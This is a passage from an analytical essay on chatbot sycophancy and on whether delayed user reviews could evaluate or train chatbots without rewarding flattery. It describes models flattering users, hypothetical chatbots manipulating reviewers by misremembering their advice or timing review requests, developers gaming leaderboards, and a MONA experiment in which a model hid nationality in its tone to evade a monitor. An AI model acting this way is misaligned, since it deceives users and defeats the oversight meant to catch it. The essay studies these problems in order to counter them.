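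These tricks supply what later reviews often lack. A deliberately bad business plan has a known right answer, and a second chatbot provides an alternative to compare with. The bakery owner could learn more in ten minutes by submitting a plan with an absurd rent than by waiting six months for her accounts. (It would only tell her that the chatbot praises bad plans, and not whether hers is one.)

After noticing the flattery, many users told ChatGPT to challenge them, and custom instructions came up in about 8% of the discussions. Some learned to skip the compliments, while others moved to a rival or stopped using AI for personal matters. Positive sentiment about sycophancy or related behaviour appeared in roughly 10% of discussions, and serious concern in roughly 9%. Some people credited ChatGPT's affirmation with helping them through trauma or isolation.

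The percentages are rough because the researchers estimated them by matching words against lists, and their search terms included words as general as "conversation" and "attitude". More importantly, people who post about sycophancy have usually noticed it, unlike many participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, so the study can't show how many users never notice it. Noshin and colleagues also note that Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more technically skilled than the public. Their methods show that ordinary users can detect sycophancy if they look for it, at least when it shows in the wording or when they already know the answer.

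### What no single user can see

Suppose 100,000 people each bring a chatbot one business idea, and 1,000 of the ideas are in the top 1%. A careful chatbot says "this is exceptional" to 2,000 people, including all 1,000 who deserve it. Anyone who hears this praise has a 50% chance of deserving it. A flattering chatbot says the same thing to 30,000 people, so the chance is at most about 3%. Users of both chatbots read the same sentence, and none of them can tell from their own conversation which chatbot they have.

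Someone who could see all the conversations would know that at least 29,000 people had been misled, because at most 1,000 of the ideas can be in the top 1%. They wouldn't have to evaluate any business plans, and no user would have to realise that anything had gone wrong. The same reasoning could expose some of the false beliefs that make individual reviews unreliable. If thousands of people report that a chatbot has confirmed their revolutionary theory of physics, the number alone is reason to suspect that it is misleading them, even if they all give it five stars.

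Contradictions between users are another pattern of this kind. If a chatbot tells a wife that her husband was entirely to blame for a quarrel, and tells him that she was, at least one of them has heard something false. Each might be delighted with the reply until they compare what they were told.

An average star rating would not show any of this. The reviews would have to record what the chatbot said, and somebody would have to compare them. This kind of pooling is most useful to outsiders, because a developer already has the conversations and can count compliments without asking for reviews.

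The developer usually can't see what happened after the chatbot gave its advice, so users' later reports could add a good deal. Suppose the chatbot told 1,000 novelists that their books were good. With the invented numbers above, 64% of good books and 18% of weak ones get at least one offer from 20 agents. If about 640 of the novelists report an offer, the praise was probably deserved. If only about 274 do, roughly 800 of the books were weak. One novelist's rejections are weak evidence that the chatbot's praise was wrong, but with a thousand novelists' results, the developer could estimate the share of weak books to within a few percentage points.

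The developer would need to know how strong and weak books usually fare, or to compare these novelists with similar ones who had used a more candid chatbot. It would also need replies from novelists who had given up. Even then, the result would show that the chatbot overpraises books but not which novelists it misled. No published study seems to have tried this with user reviews of chatbots.

The Reddit study does contain one account of how such a discovery affected a user. ChatGPT had convinced this person that a project would succeed. When many people realised that it was flattering them, which the user believed was by design, the user lost all confidence and motivation and abandoned the project. That may have been an overreaction. Learning that a chatbot praises everybody is a reason to ignore its praise, but it isn't evidence that the project was bad.

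## Can reviews be faked, bought or cultivated by the AI?

Reviews from real users describing their own experience can still mislead, because those users may be mistaken, polite or unrepresentative. Once reviews affect which chatbot sells or which version a developer releases, some people can also gain by tampering with them. Some hotels and shops already post reviews praising themselves, and some AI developers have tailored models to please the people who vote on them. A chatbot trained on later reviews might also learn to win over its reviewers instead of improving its advice.

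### Hotels that review themselves

Good fakes look like real reviews, so they are hard to count by reading. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, avoided this problem by comparing two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had used it to book at least one night at the hotel in the previous six months. Posting a fake review on Expedia therefore required paying for a room and left a credit card record.

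The two sites may attract different guests, so a gap between their ratings is weak evidence of fake reviews. The researchers therefore asked whether the gap was wider for hotels with more reason to fake them. A fake review helps only one hotel, but getting caught can hurt every hotel with the same owner. After an executive at one Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor posted a warning about that hotel and removed reviews from others in its group. An independent hotel with a small owner should therefore fake more reviews than a chain hotel whose owner has dozens of properties.

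Data from 2011 on 2,931 American hotels fit this prediction. The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor, including 37 with five stars and 30 with one or two. Mayzlin and colleagues estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel within half a kilometre of one of these independents had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel.

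Guests rarely know who owns the hotel next door, so differences in taste probably don't explain the extra bad reviews. They could more plausibly explain the extra good ones, since TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more. The method also measures only differences between types of hotel, so it would not detect fake reviews if every hotel posted ten of them.

In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied the roughly 16% of Yelp reviews that the site's software had filtered out as suspicious. The software can make mistakes, so this isn't a count of fakes. Restaurants with few or poor reviews were more likely to post fake praise for themselves, and chains were less likely to cheat, according to radio station WAER's 2013 report on an earlier draft. Local competition seemed to encourage fake attacks on rivals.

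Cheating extends beyond small or struggling businesses. Sellers on Amazon recruit shoppers in private Facebook groups and pay them to buy and review products. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) found that many of these products already had high ratings and plenty of reviews. The fake reviews raised a product's average rating only briefly, but the researchers used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy to show that manipulating ratings had a large effect on sales.

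A paid shopper actually buys the product, so a check like Expedia's wouldn't catch her. The check would be even weaker for a chatbot that anyone can use for free. If AI companies behave like hotels, an unknown start-up with one product has the strongest motive to fake reviews, because a large developer caught cheating would damage the reputation of everything it sells. The Amazon evidence suggests that having a good reputation doesn't always stop people from faking reviews.

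### Machine-written reviews and the law

Language models have made it easy to write convincing fake reviews. Earlier detection software often looked for telltale wording. In one experiment that Mayzlin and colleagues describe, writers hired to review hotels they had never visited were less specific about the layout than real reviewers. A hotel employee could easily supply those details, and so can a chatbot if someone gives it the floor plan.

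The Transparency Company, which uses software to look for fake reviews, examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services in 2024. It judged nearly 14% of them likely to be fake, and was highly confident that 2.3 million, or about 3%, were at least partly written by AI. These are a detection company's estimates, and an AI-written review can be sincere. The bakery owner, for example, might dictate her complaints to a chatbot and ask it to tidy them up. If she is complaining about that same chatbot, it might soften what she said.

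Who reviews what can also reveal fake reviews. Sellers have to buy them from a fairly small pool of people, so the same reviewers keep turning up on the same suspicious products. A researcher who studies these Facebook groups told Nautilus that this pattern identifies such products with high accuracy, and it works however well the reviews are written. It may work less well if one person can run thousands of AI-controlled accounts and never use the same one twice.

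A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, since October 2024. The rule also bars businesses from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and courts can fine those who knowingly break it more than $50,000 per violation. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations. That month it also withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping subscribers produce false reviews in bulk. The government was evidently more willing to pursue businesses that use fake reviews than those that supply the writing tools.

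The rule would cover a developer that bought praise for its chatbot on a public site. It probably wouldn't cover fake feedback submitted through a private form, because nobody publishes it. It also doesn't stop a chatbot from getting five-star reviews by charming users.

### Twenty-seven versions of one model

AI developers can raise their scores without fake voters. Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, lets developers test unreleased models under codenames. Arena tells visitors that their feedback can influence which of these models "move forward", so developers can use the votes to choose among them.

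In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues used records of two million Arena contests to argue that this system favoured a few large companies. A company could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs.

This helps even if the versions are equally good, because every score is partly luck. When the researchers secretly entered the same model twice, one copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. But a company allowed to choose would publish the higher score. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average,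 the best of 10 about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

Singh and colleagues simulated larger gains, though their paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new people voted. It also said that any developer could test several versions, under a policy it had published in March 2024. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks, and Arena earns money from the labs.

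Arena is right that fresh votes remove luck, but they don't remove an advantage gained by flattering voters. Suppose 27 versions of a chatbot give equally good advice but flatter people to different degrees, which makes their true Arena scores vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. Luck adds random variation with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring version will on average score about 36 points above the middle of the group. Fresh votes would remove the roughly 11 points that came from luck and leave the 25 that came from flattery.

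The Decoder reported that Arena's operators defended private testing by saying that if it helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". This is reasonable when people prefer the better answer, but the ranking also rewards whatever else they prefer.

Developers can also use Arena data as a training signal. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test questions taken from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data had limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. The result still suggests that a model can improve on the test it trained for without improving much elsewhere.

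### The two versions of Llama 4

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Users soon noticed that the public version lacked this style.

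In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise online) notes that Meta had labelled the model as experimental and that no rule specifically banned customised ones. Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder.

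The experimental version's high rank doesn't indicate how much the customisation helped, and nobody showed that it was sycophantic. But its developer had the means and the incentive to tune it for momentary approval, and nothing in the votes indicated a problem.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, requires a developer that releases a model early on Arena to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Arena also marks the scores of models it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These rules address swapped models and lucky scores, but developers may still test several versions, see the results privately, and choose the one voters like best. Researchers have also shown that dishonest votes from outsiders can shift Arena's rankings.

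A ranking based on six-month reviews would be harder to exploit in this way. A developer would have to wait half a year for each set of results, and would probably have replaced the model by then. The delay protects the ranking but also makes it less useful to honest developers.

### What a chatbot could learn from later reviews

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to earn good reviews from users after six months. Training reinforces whatever behavior tends to come before a good review. That could be giving sound advice, but it could also be anything that makes the user more generous or changes what she remembers. This can happen without the chatbot intending it, just as Meta's chatbot learned without a plan that saying goodbye earned hearts.

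A chatbot can improve its reviews by lowering users' expectations. Suppose the bakery will make £2,500 a month. A forecast of £3,500 will please the owner today but disappoint her later, while a forecast of £1,500 will leave her pleasantly surprised. Immediate ratings therefore favour forecasts that are too high, and later reviews may favour ones that are too low. A chatbot rewarded for both might do best by starting with the high figure and quietly lowering it before the review is due.

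A chatbot could also raise its rating by choosing when to ask for a review. Suppose the owner's opinion changes from month to month, and she is equally likely to give two, three, four or five stars. A developer who asks in a random month will get 3.5 stars on average, but a chatbot that waits until she has just thanked it for something might get 4.5. The developer can prevent this by setting the date at random and keeping the chatbot out of the process.

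It would be harder to stop a chatbot from influencing how she remembers its advice. Six months after praising the plan, it could say that it had always stressed the risks, and quote the one cautious sentence from a long, enthusiastic reply. If takings are poor, it could keep steering the conversation towards the landlord rather than the plan. Showing her the original exchange before she writes the review would correct the false account of the advice, but not the focus on the landlord.

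Attachment also raises ratings in later reviews. The #keep4o campaign showed that some users will defend a model they have grown fond of. A chatbot that remembers the names of a user's children and comforts her after a bad day may get an extra star, even if its business advice is poor. Some of that extra credit is deserved because comfort has value, but training can't separate comfort from dependence if both lead to the same review.

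These are arguments about incentives. No published experiment seems to have trained a chatbot on reviews that real users wrote months later and checked whether such habits appear.

### Does delay encourage longer-range manipulation?

A thumbs-up comes straight after a reply, so training a chatbot on thumbs one reply at a time does little to reward it for influencing the user's later ratings. With a six-month review, a user might receive 500 messages before she rates the chatbot. If the developer credits the review to all of them, training can reward combinations of messages that might each look harmless on their own, such as reassuring her in January, blaming her landlord in April and asking for a review after a good week in June.

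This makes delayed rewards potentially more dangerous, but it also makes the manipulation harder to learn. One rating after 500 messages gives little information about which messages earned it, so training might need an enormous number of reviews to discover a strategy like this. Learning to flatter the user in a single reply is much easier. Williams and colleagues also showed in simulations that a chatbot can learn harmful manipulation from feedback within a short conversation, so instant ratings aren't safe either. The case against delay is stronger for future systems that can work out how to influence a reviewer without first discovering it by chance in training.

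The problem is deeper if the chatbot changes what the user wants. Training usually treats a person's preferences as fixed, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when they aren't. Suppose the bakery owner is cautious at first and would hate to risk her savings. After months of encouragement, she sees herself as a bold entrepreneur and is proud of having risked them, even though the bakery has failed. Her earlier self would give the chatbot one star, and her later self five.

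A six-month review is automatically based on the user's later preferences. That is often right, since people learn from experience and she may have discovered she loves running a business. But it also lets a chatbot improve its score by turning her into someone who approves of what it did. Using only her original preferences would prevent this, but it would also penalise the chatbot for helping her learn. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining good behaviour when preferences can change. All of them either allowed influence that people might not want or made the AI too cautious to be useful.

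### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a training method that deliberately ignores outcomes. It is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it for AI systems that take several steps to complete a task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step earns credit for the rewards that follow, so training favours

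reward now + expected future rewards

Under MONA, it favours

reward now + an overseer's estimate of how useful this step will be later

The overseer rates each step by its expected consequences, without waiting to see what happens. A step that secretly sets up a high score later therefore earns nothing extra unless the overseer can see why it would help.

In one experiment, a language model judged invented loan applications in two steps. It first summarised the application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a second model penalised any reference to it. It then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its own summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without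 using nationality was

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Ordinary training raised the score above 0.4, although the monitor penalised almost nothing. The model had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant, whom the data marked for rejection, than for a Welsh one. The version trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions.

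The researchers then changed the test for approval from whether the summary looked good to whether a fixed copy of the model made the correct decision after reading it. The hidden signals came back, because the summary could now earn approval by steering the copy. A later review can be gamed in a similar way, since a chatbot's earlier messages can steer the person who will judge it.

Farquhar and colleagues contrast their method with the hindsight training of Liang and colleagues, which improved shopping advice by rating it after a simulated purchase. They argue that foresight, together with other ways of improving oversight, will be safer for AI systems much more capable than people. They rank simulated outcomes between foresight and real outcomes for safety, because a model can't exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out but can exploit whatever it includes.

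For today's chatbots, the case for hindsight is stronger than this might suggest. MONA can't prevent sycophancy within a single reply, as its designers acknowledge, and that is the kind that thumbs ratings reward. It also still rewards a model for persuading the overseer that its advice will turn out well, which is the problem hindsight was meant to solve. The designers don't recommend MONA for current systems. It can also reduce performance, because an overseer may mark down a good idea that she doesn't understand. In a famous 2016 match, for example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move that baffled top players and later proved brilliant.

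Hindsight works best when the result comes quickly, somebody can check it, and the chatbot can't influence the judge in between. For example, a buyer can quickly check whether a television has 8K resolution. Foresight is better when the chatbot will keep talking to the user for months and a competent outsider can already see what is wrong. An accountant, who has no reason to be swayed by praise for the bakery plan, could spot on the first day that it assumes full sales from the first week.

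MONA offers little support for going back to thumbs-up ratings, because it depends on an overseer whose predictions are worth trusting. A thumbs-up is also a judgment made before the outcome, but it comes from the person the chatbot has just flattered.

### What it costs to corrupt a click or a review

Outsiders have less reason to fake private thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than public reviews. A developer that faked its own ratings would only mislead itself, and other companies can't advertise with scores the public never sees, though a rival might still want to spoil the data. Public reviews sell products, so they attract the kind of cheating found on Amazon. If those reviews also trained the product, there would be even more reason to fake them.

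It also takes fewer fakes to shift a score when there are fewer honest ratings. If 80% of ratings are positive, raising that to 81% takes about 5.3 fake positives for every 100 honest ratings. That is about 53,000 fake clicks for a million thumbs ratings, but only about 105 fake reviews for 2,000 honest ones. At invented prices of 1p per click and £10 per review, the clicks would cost about £530 and the reviews about £1,050. Each review costs a thousand times as much as a click, but the total is only about twice as high because so few people write reviews. A developer could make faking more expensive by inviting randomly chosen users with long account histories to write reviews, so that a cheat couldn't just open new accounts and volunteer.

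A chatbot can easily corrupt a thumbs-up, since one flattering sentence may be enough. A good review after six months requires the user to stay satisfied as the consequences of its advice unfold. This is much harder to achieve dishonestly, but only if she can see those consequences clearly.

The damage also depends on how the developer uses the reviews. A chatbot that happens to manipulate its users may win a comparison between two finished versions, but only training on the reviews would teach it to manipulate them. Using reviews only to choose between finished versions is therefore safer, as long as the developer doesn't select among too many. A company that tests 27 versions, builds 27 more from the winner and repeats this for years is effectively training on its reviews.

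## How could reviews be turned into a usable signal?

No developer appears to have published an account of training a chatbot on reviews that many users gave weeks or months after using it, or of using such reviews to choose between finished versions. Companies and researchers have tried parts of the idea separately, mostly on video and social media sites. Their experience suggests that a large developer could already use later reviews to compare versions of a chatbot. Training on them would be much harder, because a review seldom shows which reply led to it.

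### What people have tried so far

Some language models have already learned from customer reviews, but not from reviews of themselves. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li et al., 2025) turned text that people had posted online into preference data. In its example, somebody writes that a cast-iron pan gives a steak a better crust than a grill does. A language model writes a question that the text would answer, such as how best to cook a steak, and checks that the text contains enough information to answer it. The chatbot in training drafts several answers, and a reward model scores them using the original text as a reference. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a training pair, so an answer that recommends the pan would be preferred to one that recommends the grill.

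With 60,000 texts, this raised a small model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 17.1% to 35.9%, with GPT-4 Turbo also acting as the judge. The same training method reached only 26.6% with a standard set of prompts. Most of the texts were web pages, forum answers, mathematics and code, but the researchers also tried book reviews from Goodreads. On questions about books, the model trained on reviews beat the general model in 26.3% of comparisons, lost in 19.3% and tied in the rest.

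The reviewers were writing about books, so the model learned what they knew about books. If a developer used this method on bakery reviews, its chatbot might learn that customers hate queues, which would improve its advice. But it wouldn't learn that it had flattered a baker in an earlier conversation. Tan and colleagues didn't test for sycophancy.

Other companies have used delayed feedback on the chatbot itself, but they recorded what users did instead of asking what they thought. Kaon's *From Single-Turn RLHF to Temporal Preference Learning*, an undated company post about AI companions, describes rewarding a model for reading time, continued chatting and return visits. It reports that the share of new users who were still around after a week rose by 14.6%. The post gives few details of the experiment, and people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

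In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI promised to improve how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It again gave no method, and said it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes learning from later actions, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking. These may reflect people's opinions more accurately than ratings do, because people don't keep a bad product out of politeness. But the proposal is for future work, and most advice doesn't lead to anything as clear as a returned purchase.

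Video and social media companies have come closest to using pooled user reports. YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". It then trains a model to predict how other viewers would have answered, and checks the predictions against real answers it held back. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), five of the seven platforms at an industry workshop used surveys about individual posts or videos, and two used surveys of overall satisfaction to evaluate product changes. These surveys show that pooling users' reports is practical, but a viewer can usually judge a video once she has watched it, while the bakery owner needs months to reach a judgment.

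### Asking about events before satisfaction

To learn how its chatbot's advice turned out, a developer could list everyone who asked for practical advice in one week of March and invite a random sample of them to answer a survey in September. The list should include people who have since stopped using the chatbot, so the developer would need to send invitations by email as well as in the app. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that short experiments on online platforms tend to over-represent very active users and can miss inactive ones entirely.

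A month might be long enough to judge advice about a washing machine, but six months may be too short to judge a plan for a bakery. A developer that didn't know how long to wait could survey a random half of the sample after one month and the other half after six. If the two groups gave similar answers about washing machines but different ones about business plans, the developer could use the shorter delay for washing machines.

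The survey would show each person one of her old conversations, which the developer would pick at random so that she didn't just choose the most memorable one. It would ask whether she followed the advice, what happened, what else affected the result, and whether she had since learned that anything the chatbot told her was false. It would then ask how satisfied she was. This question would come last because if she gave a rating first, she might describe events in a way that justified it.

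Specific questions have also worked better than general ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that platform changes often affected how many people reported seeing certain content or having certain experiences, but seldom measurably affected overall satisfaction. Several workshop participants had also struggled to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering mostly favourable options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

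The developer should keep the answers private until the survey closes and then publish only pooled results, much as Airbnb hid reviews until both sides had written theirs. That would keep respondents from being swayed by each other's answers, though they could still read about the chatbot elsewhere.

Finally, the developer should check some answers against evidence that doesn't come from the user's own judgment. With her permission, it might look at a bakery's accounts or ask an accountant to assess the original plan without telling him how the shop did. Suppose 72% of version A's users and 70% of version B's report that the advice worked. The checks confirm 80% of the positive reports for A but 90% of those for B. The confirmed success rates are then

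version A: 0.72 × 0.80 = 57.6%

version B: 0.70 × 0.90 = 63.0%

Version B is now ahead. With 400 checks for each version, the margin of error on the 5.4-point gap would be just under 4 points, so even a fairly small number of checks could reveal that a version's users were satisfied only because it had misled them. The developer has to check each version separately, because a single correction for both would assume that they mislead users equally.

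### Allowing for people who don't reply

Most people ignore surveys, so a random sample of invitations doesn't produce a random sample of replies. On eBay, silence often meant mild disappointment, but a developer can't assume the same about everyone who ignores an email. It can use inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to people from groups that rarely reply:

weighted average = sum of (answer ÷ chance of replying) / sum of (1 ÷ chance of replying)

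Each answer counts as 1 if the person is satisfied and 0 if she isn't. Suppose 30% of daily users reply but only 5% of occasional users do.

| | Daily users | Occasional users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Replied | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Satisfied, among those who replied | 540 | 260 | 800 (80%) |
| Estimated satisfied, among those invited | 1,800 | 5,200 | 7,000 (70%) |

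Each daily user who replies stands for about 3.3 people, and each occasional user for 20. Weighting the replies this way lowers the estimated satisfaction rate from 80% to 70%. It also makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because the result depends heavily on 400 people. The 1,000 replies give about as much precision as 570 replies from a survey in which everyone was equally likely to reply.

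The correction works only if people who reply resemble the silent people in the same group. If satisfied occasional users were twice as likely to reply as dissatisfied ones, about 48% of occasional users would be satisfied, not 65%, and the overall figure would be about 57%. The developer couldn't detect this from the replies alone. It could pick a few hundred silent people at random and try much harder to reach them, by phone or with a payment that doesn't depend on what they say. Any difference between their answers and those of people who replied at once would give the developer an estimate of the remaining bias.

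### Would a truth serum help?

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring method, the Bayesian truth serum, that rewards people for honest answers even when nobody can check them. Each person gives her own answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. Her score is

ln(actual share who gave her answer ÷ typical predicted share) + a score for the accuracy of her prediction

The typical predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose people are asked whether the chatbot's advice turned out badly, and the typical prediction is that 15% will say yes, but 30% do. The first part of the score is then ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69 for people who said yes and ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19 for people who said no. If the developer pays people according to their scores, answers that are more common than expected earn more.

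This encourages honesty because people's own experience affects what they expect of others. Someone who got bad advice has reason to think bad advice is more common than other people suppose. She should therefore expect "yes" to be surprisingly common, so answering honestly maximises her expected score, provided the group is large and the others are honest too.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise those, and paying people by their scores made their answers more truthful. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes two drawbacks of the method. It needs many respondents, which a large developer has, and people can sometimes earn at least as much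 by all following a dishonest strategy as by answering honestly. Strangers are unlikely to coordinate like that, but people in an organised campaign to save a favourite model might.

The truth serum could therefore make polite users more candid. It wouldn't help with the more serious problem for sycophancy, which is users who sincerely believe bad advice, because their honest answers are wrong.

The predictions might still be useful for a question about the chatbot in general. Suppose 35% of users have noticed that it flatters people, and they predict that 40% of users will say so. The other 65% haven't noticed, and they predict that 10% will say so. The average prediction is about 20%, well below the actual 35%, so "it flatters people" is surprisingly popular even though most users disagree. Prelec and others have proposed choosing the surprisingly popular answer instead of the majority's,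 because people who know something that isn't widely known often realize that others don't know it. Nobody seems to have tried this with reviews of chatbots, and it wouldn't identify which users the chatbot had misled.

A chatbot can also answer the truth-serum questions itself. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) asked a model the same true-or-false question several times while a user pressed it towards one answer. Each time, the model also predicted how often it would answer "true" in its other attempts. The researchers scored the attempts with the truth serum, as if each came from a different respondent, and used the scores as the training reward. The model changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

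The method used no reviews, human ratings or correct answers. It did about as well as two methods that train on correct answers, but needed much more computing power. It encourages a model to report what it already believes, so it can't correct false beliefs. A true-or-false question is also much simpler than a bakery plan. Still, the result suggests that developers can remove some sycophancy without waiting for reviews.

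### Which reply earned the review?

By September, the bakery owner may have received 500 replies from the chatbot. If she gives it two stars, the rating alone doesn't show which of those replies training should discourage. Showing her one old conversation solves this credit problem only when the outcome depended mainly on that conversation.

If a user leaves a two-star review after 500 replies, a developer could give every reply two stars and hope that the errors cancel out across users. Suppose uncritical praise for a business plan lowers the eventual review by 0.2 stars on average, and other influences make reviews vary with a standard deviation of 1 star. About 400 reviews from people who got such praise, and 400 from similar people who didn't, would usually be enough to detect the difference. But the people who got the praise may have had different plans, so the developer could easily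 blame the praise for a difference that the plans caused.

Nie and colleagues found this kind of confusion in Meta's models for predicting users' reactions. The rate of positive reactions differed between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could score well by identifying the type instead of judging the reply. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had sounded earlier. A model trained on six-month reviews might similarly give low scores to good advice about debt if people who ask about debt are unhappier than people who ask about holidays.

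Kaon tries to limit such mistakes by looking back only a certain distance and blaming mainly the replies where a conversation changed direction sharply and became inconsistent. It warns that spreading the blame over every reply makes a model too cautious. This approach may work when a fictional character suddenly forgets her own name, but it would probably miss flattery, because a reply that agrees with the user doesn't change the conversation's direction.

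Random assignment lets a developer use reviews without knowing which replies made the difference. The developer can randomly assign users to two finished versions, survey them later and keep the version with better reports. This uses reviews only to choose between versions. To learn what to train, the developer can test one habit at a time. For example, the chatbot could ask a random half of users about costs before judging their business plans. If that half later reports better results, the developer can credit the habit and train future versions to ask about costs.

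Another approach is to train a reward model to predict the user's later report from the conversation, much as YouTube predicts survey answers. The model could score new replies immediately, including replies to people who would never answer a survey. It might also learn patterns that individual users can't see. Suppose thousands of bakers reported trouble after a chatbot praised plans that assumed full sales from the first week. Even if each baker blamed her landlord, the reward model could learn to give such praise a low score.

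These predictions would probably be weak for individual users. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual survey answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Averages over many conversations can be much more accurate, and Han and colleagues predicted very accurately how the rate of hearts would change between versions of Meta's chatbot. But a heart is a reaction to a single reply, not a report on months of use. A chatbot could also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so it would be safer to use the predictions to compare versions first, and to train on them only if they match the results of new surveys.

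### Predicting six-month reports from the first week

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed a way to estimate long-term effects from early signs, which they call a surrogate index. The developer first studies past users for whom it has both early measures and six-month reports. The index is

expected six-month report, given the early measures and the user's background

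The developer then runs a short experiment on a new version, calculates each user's index, and compares the averages. An early measure might be whether the user still thinks the advice is sound after a week, or whether she has checked it with somebody else.

Suppose that in past data, 80% of people who still thought the advice was sound after a week were satisfied six months later, compared with 40% of the others. With the old version, 70% think it is sound after a week, and with the new version 75% do. The index predicts

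old version: 0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 40% = 68%

new version: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%

The new version seems to be two points better, and the developer has waited only a week to find out.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's three assumptions. The experiment must assign users to versions fairly, as randomisation does. Once we know a user's early measures and background, knowing which version they used must not help predict their later outcome. The link between early measures and later outcomes must be the same in the past data as in the new experiment.

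Flattery could easily break the second and third assumptions. Suppose the new version gets its 75% by being more reassuring, so that only 70% of the people who think its advice is sound after a week are satisfied at six months. Its true six-month satisfaction rate is then 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 40% = 62.5%, 5.5 points below the old version's. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a similar danger, the surrogate paradox, in which a change increases short-term engagement but reduces the number of people who stay. The past data can also mislead because careful people may both check advice and run better bakeries, so getting everyone to check advice might help less than the index predicts.

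*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing customer treatments based only on short-term revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing policy. These results are encouraging for the method, but revenue is much easier to measure than the quality of personal advice.

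Experts from 15 online platforms discussed these methods at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe, and mostly agreed that changes that look good in the short run seldom turn out to be harmful later. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Developers may therefore not need six-month reviews for most changes to a chatbot.

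The exceptions often involved the quality of what people saw. When Facebook removed some quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Flattery may work like clickbait, since people enjoy it now and may regret it later. A surrogate index can also stop working once a team tries to raise it. One participant gave the example of sending people a notification every seven days to increase activity on day seven. A chatbot trained to get a good answer from users after a week might likewise learn to reassure them on day six.

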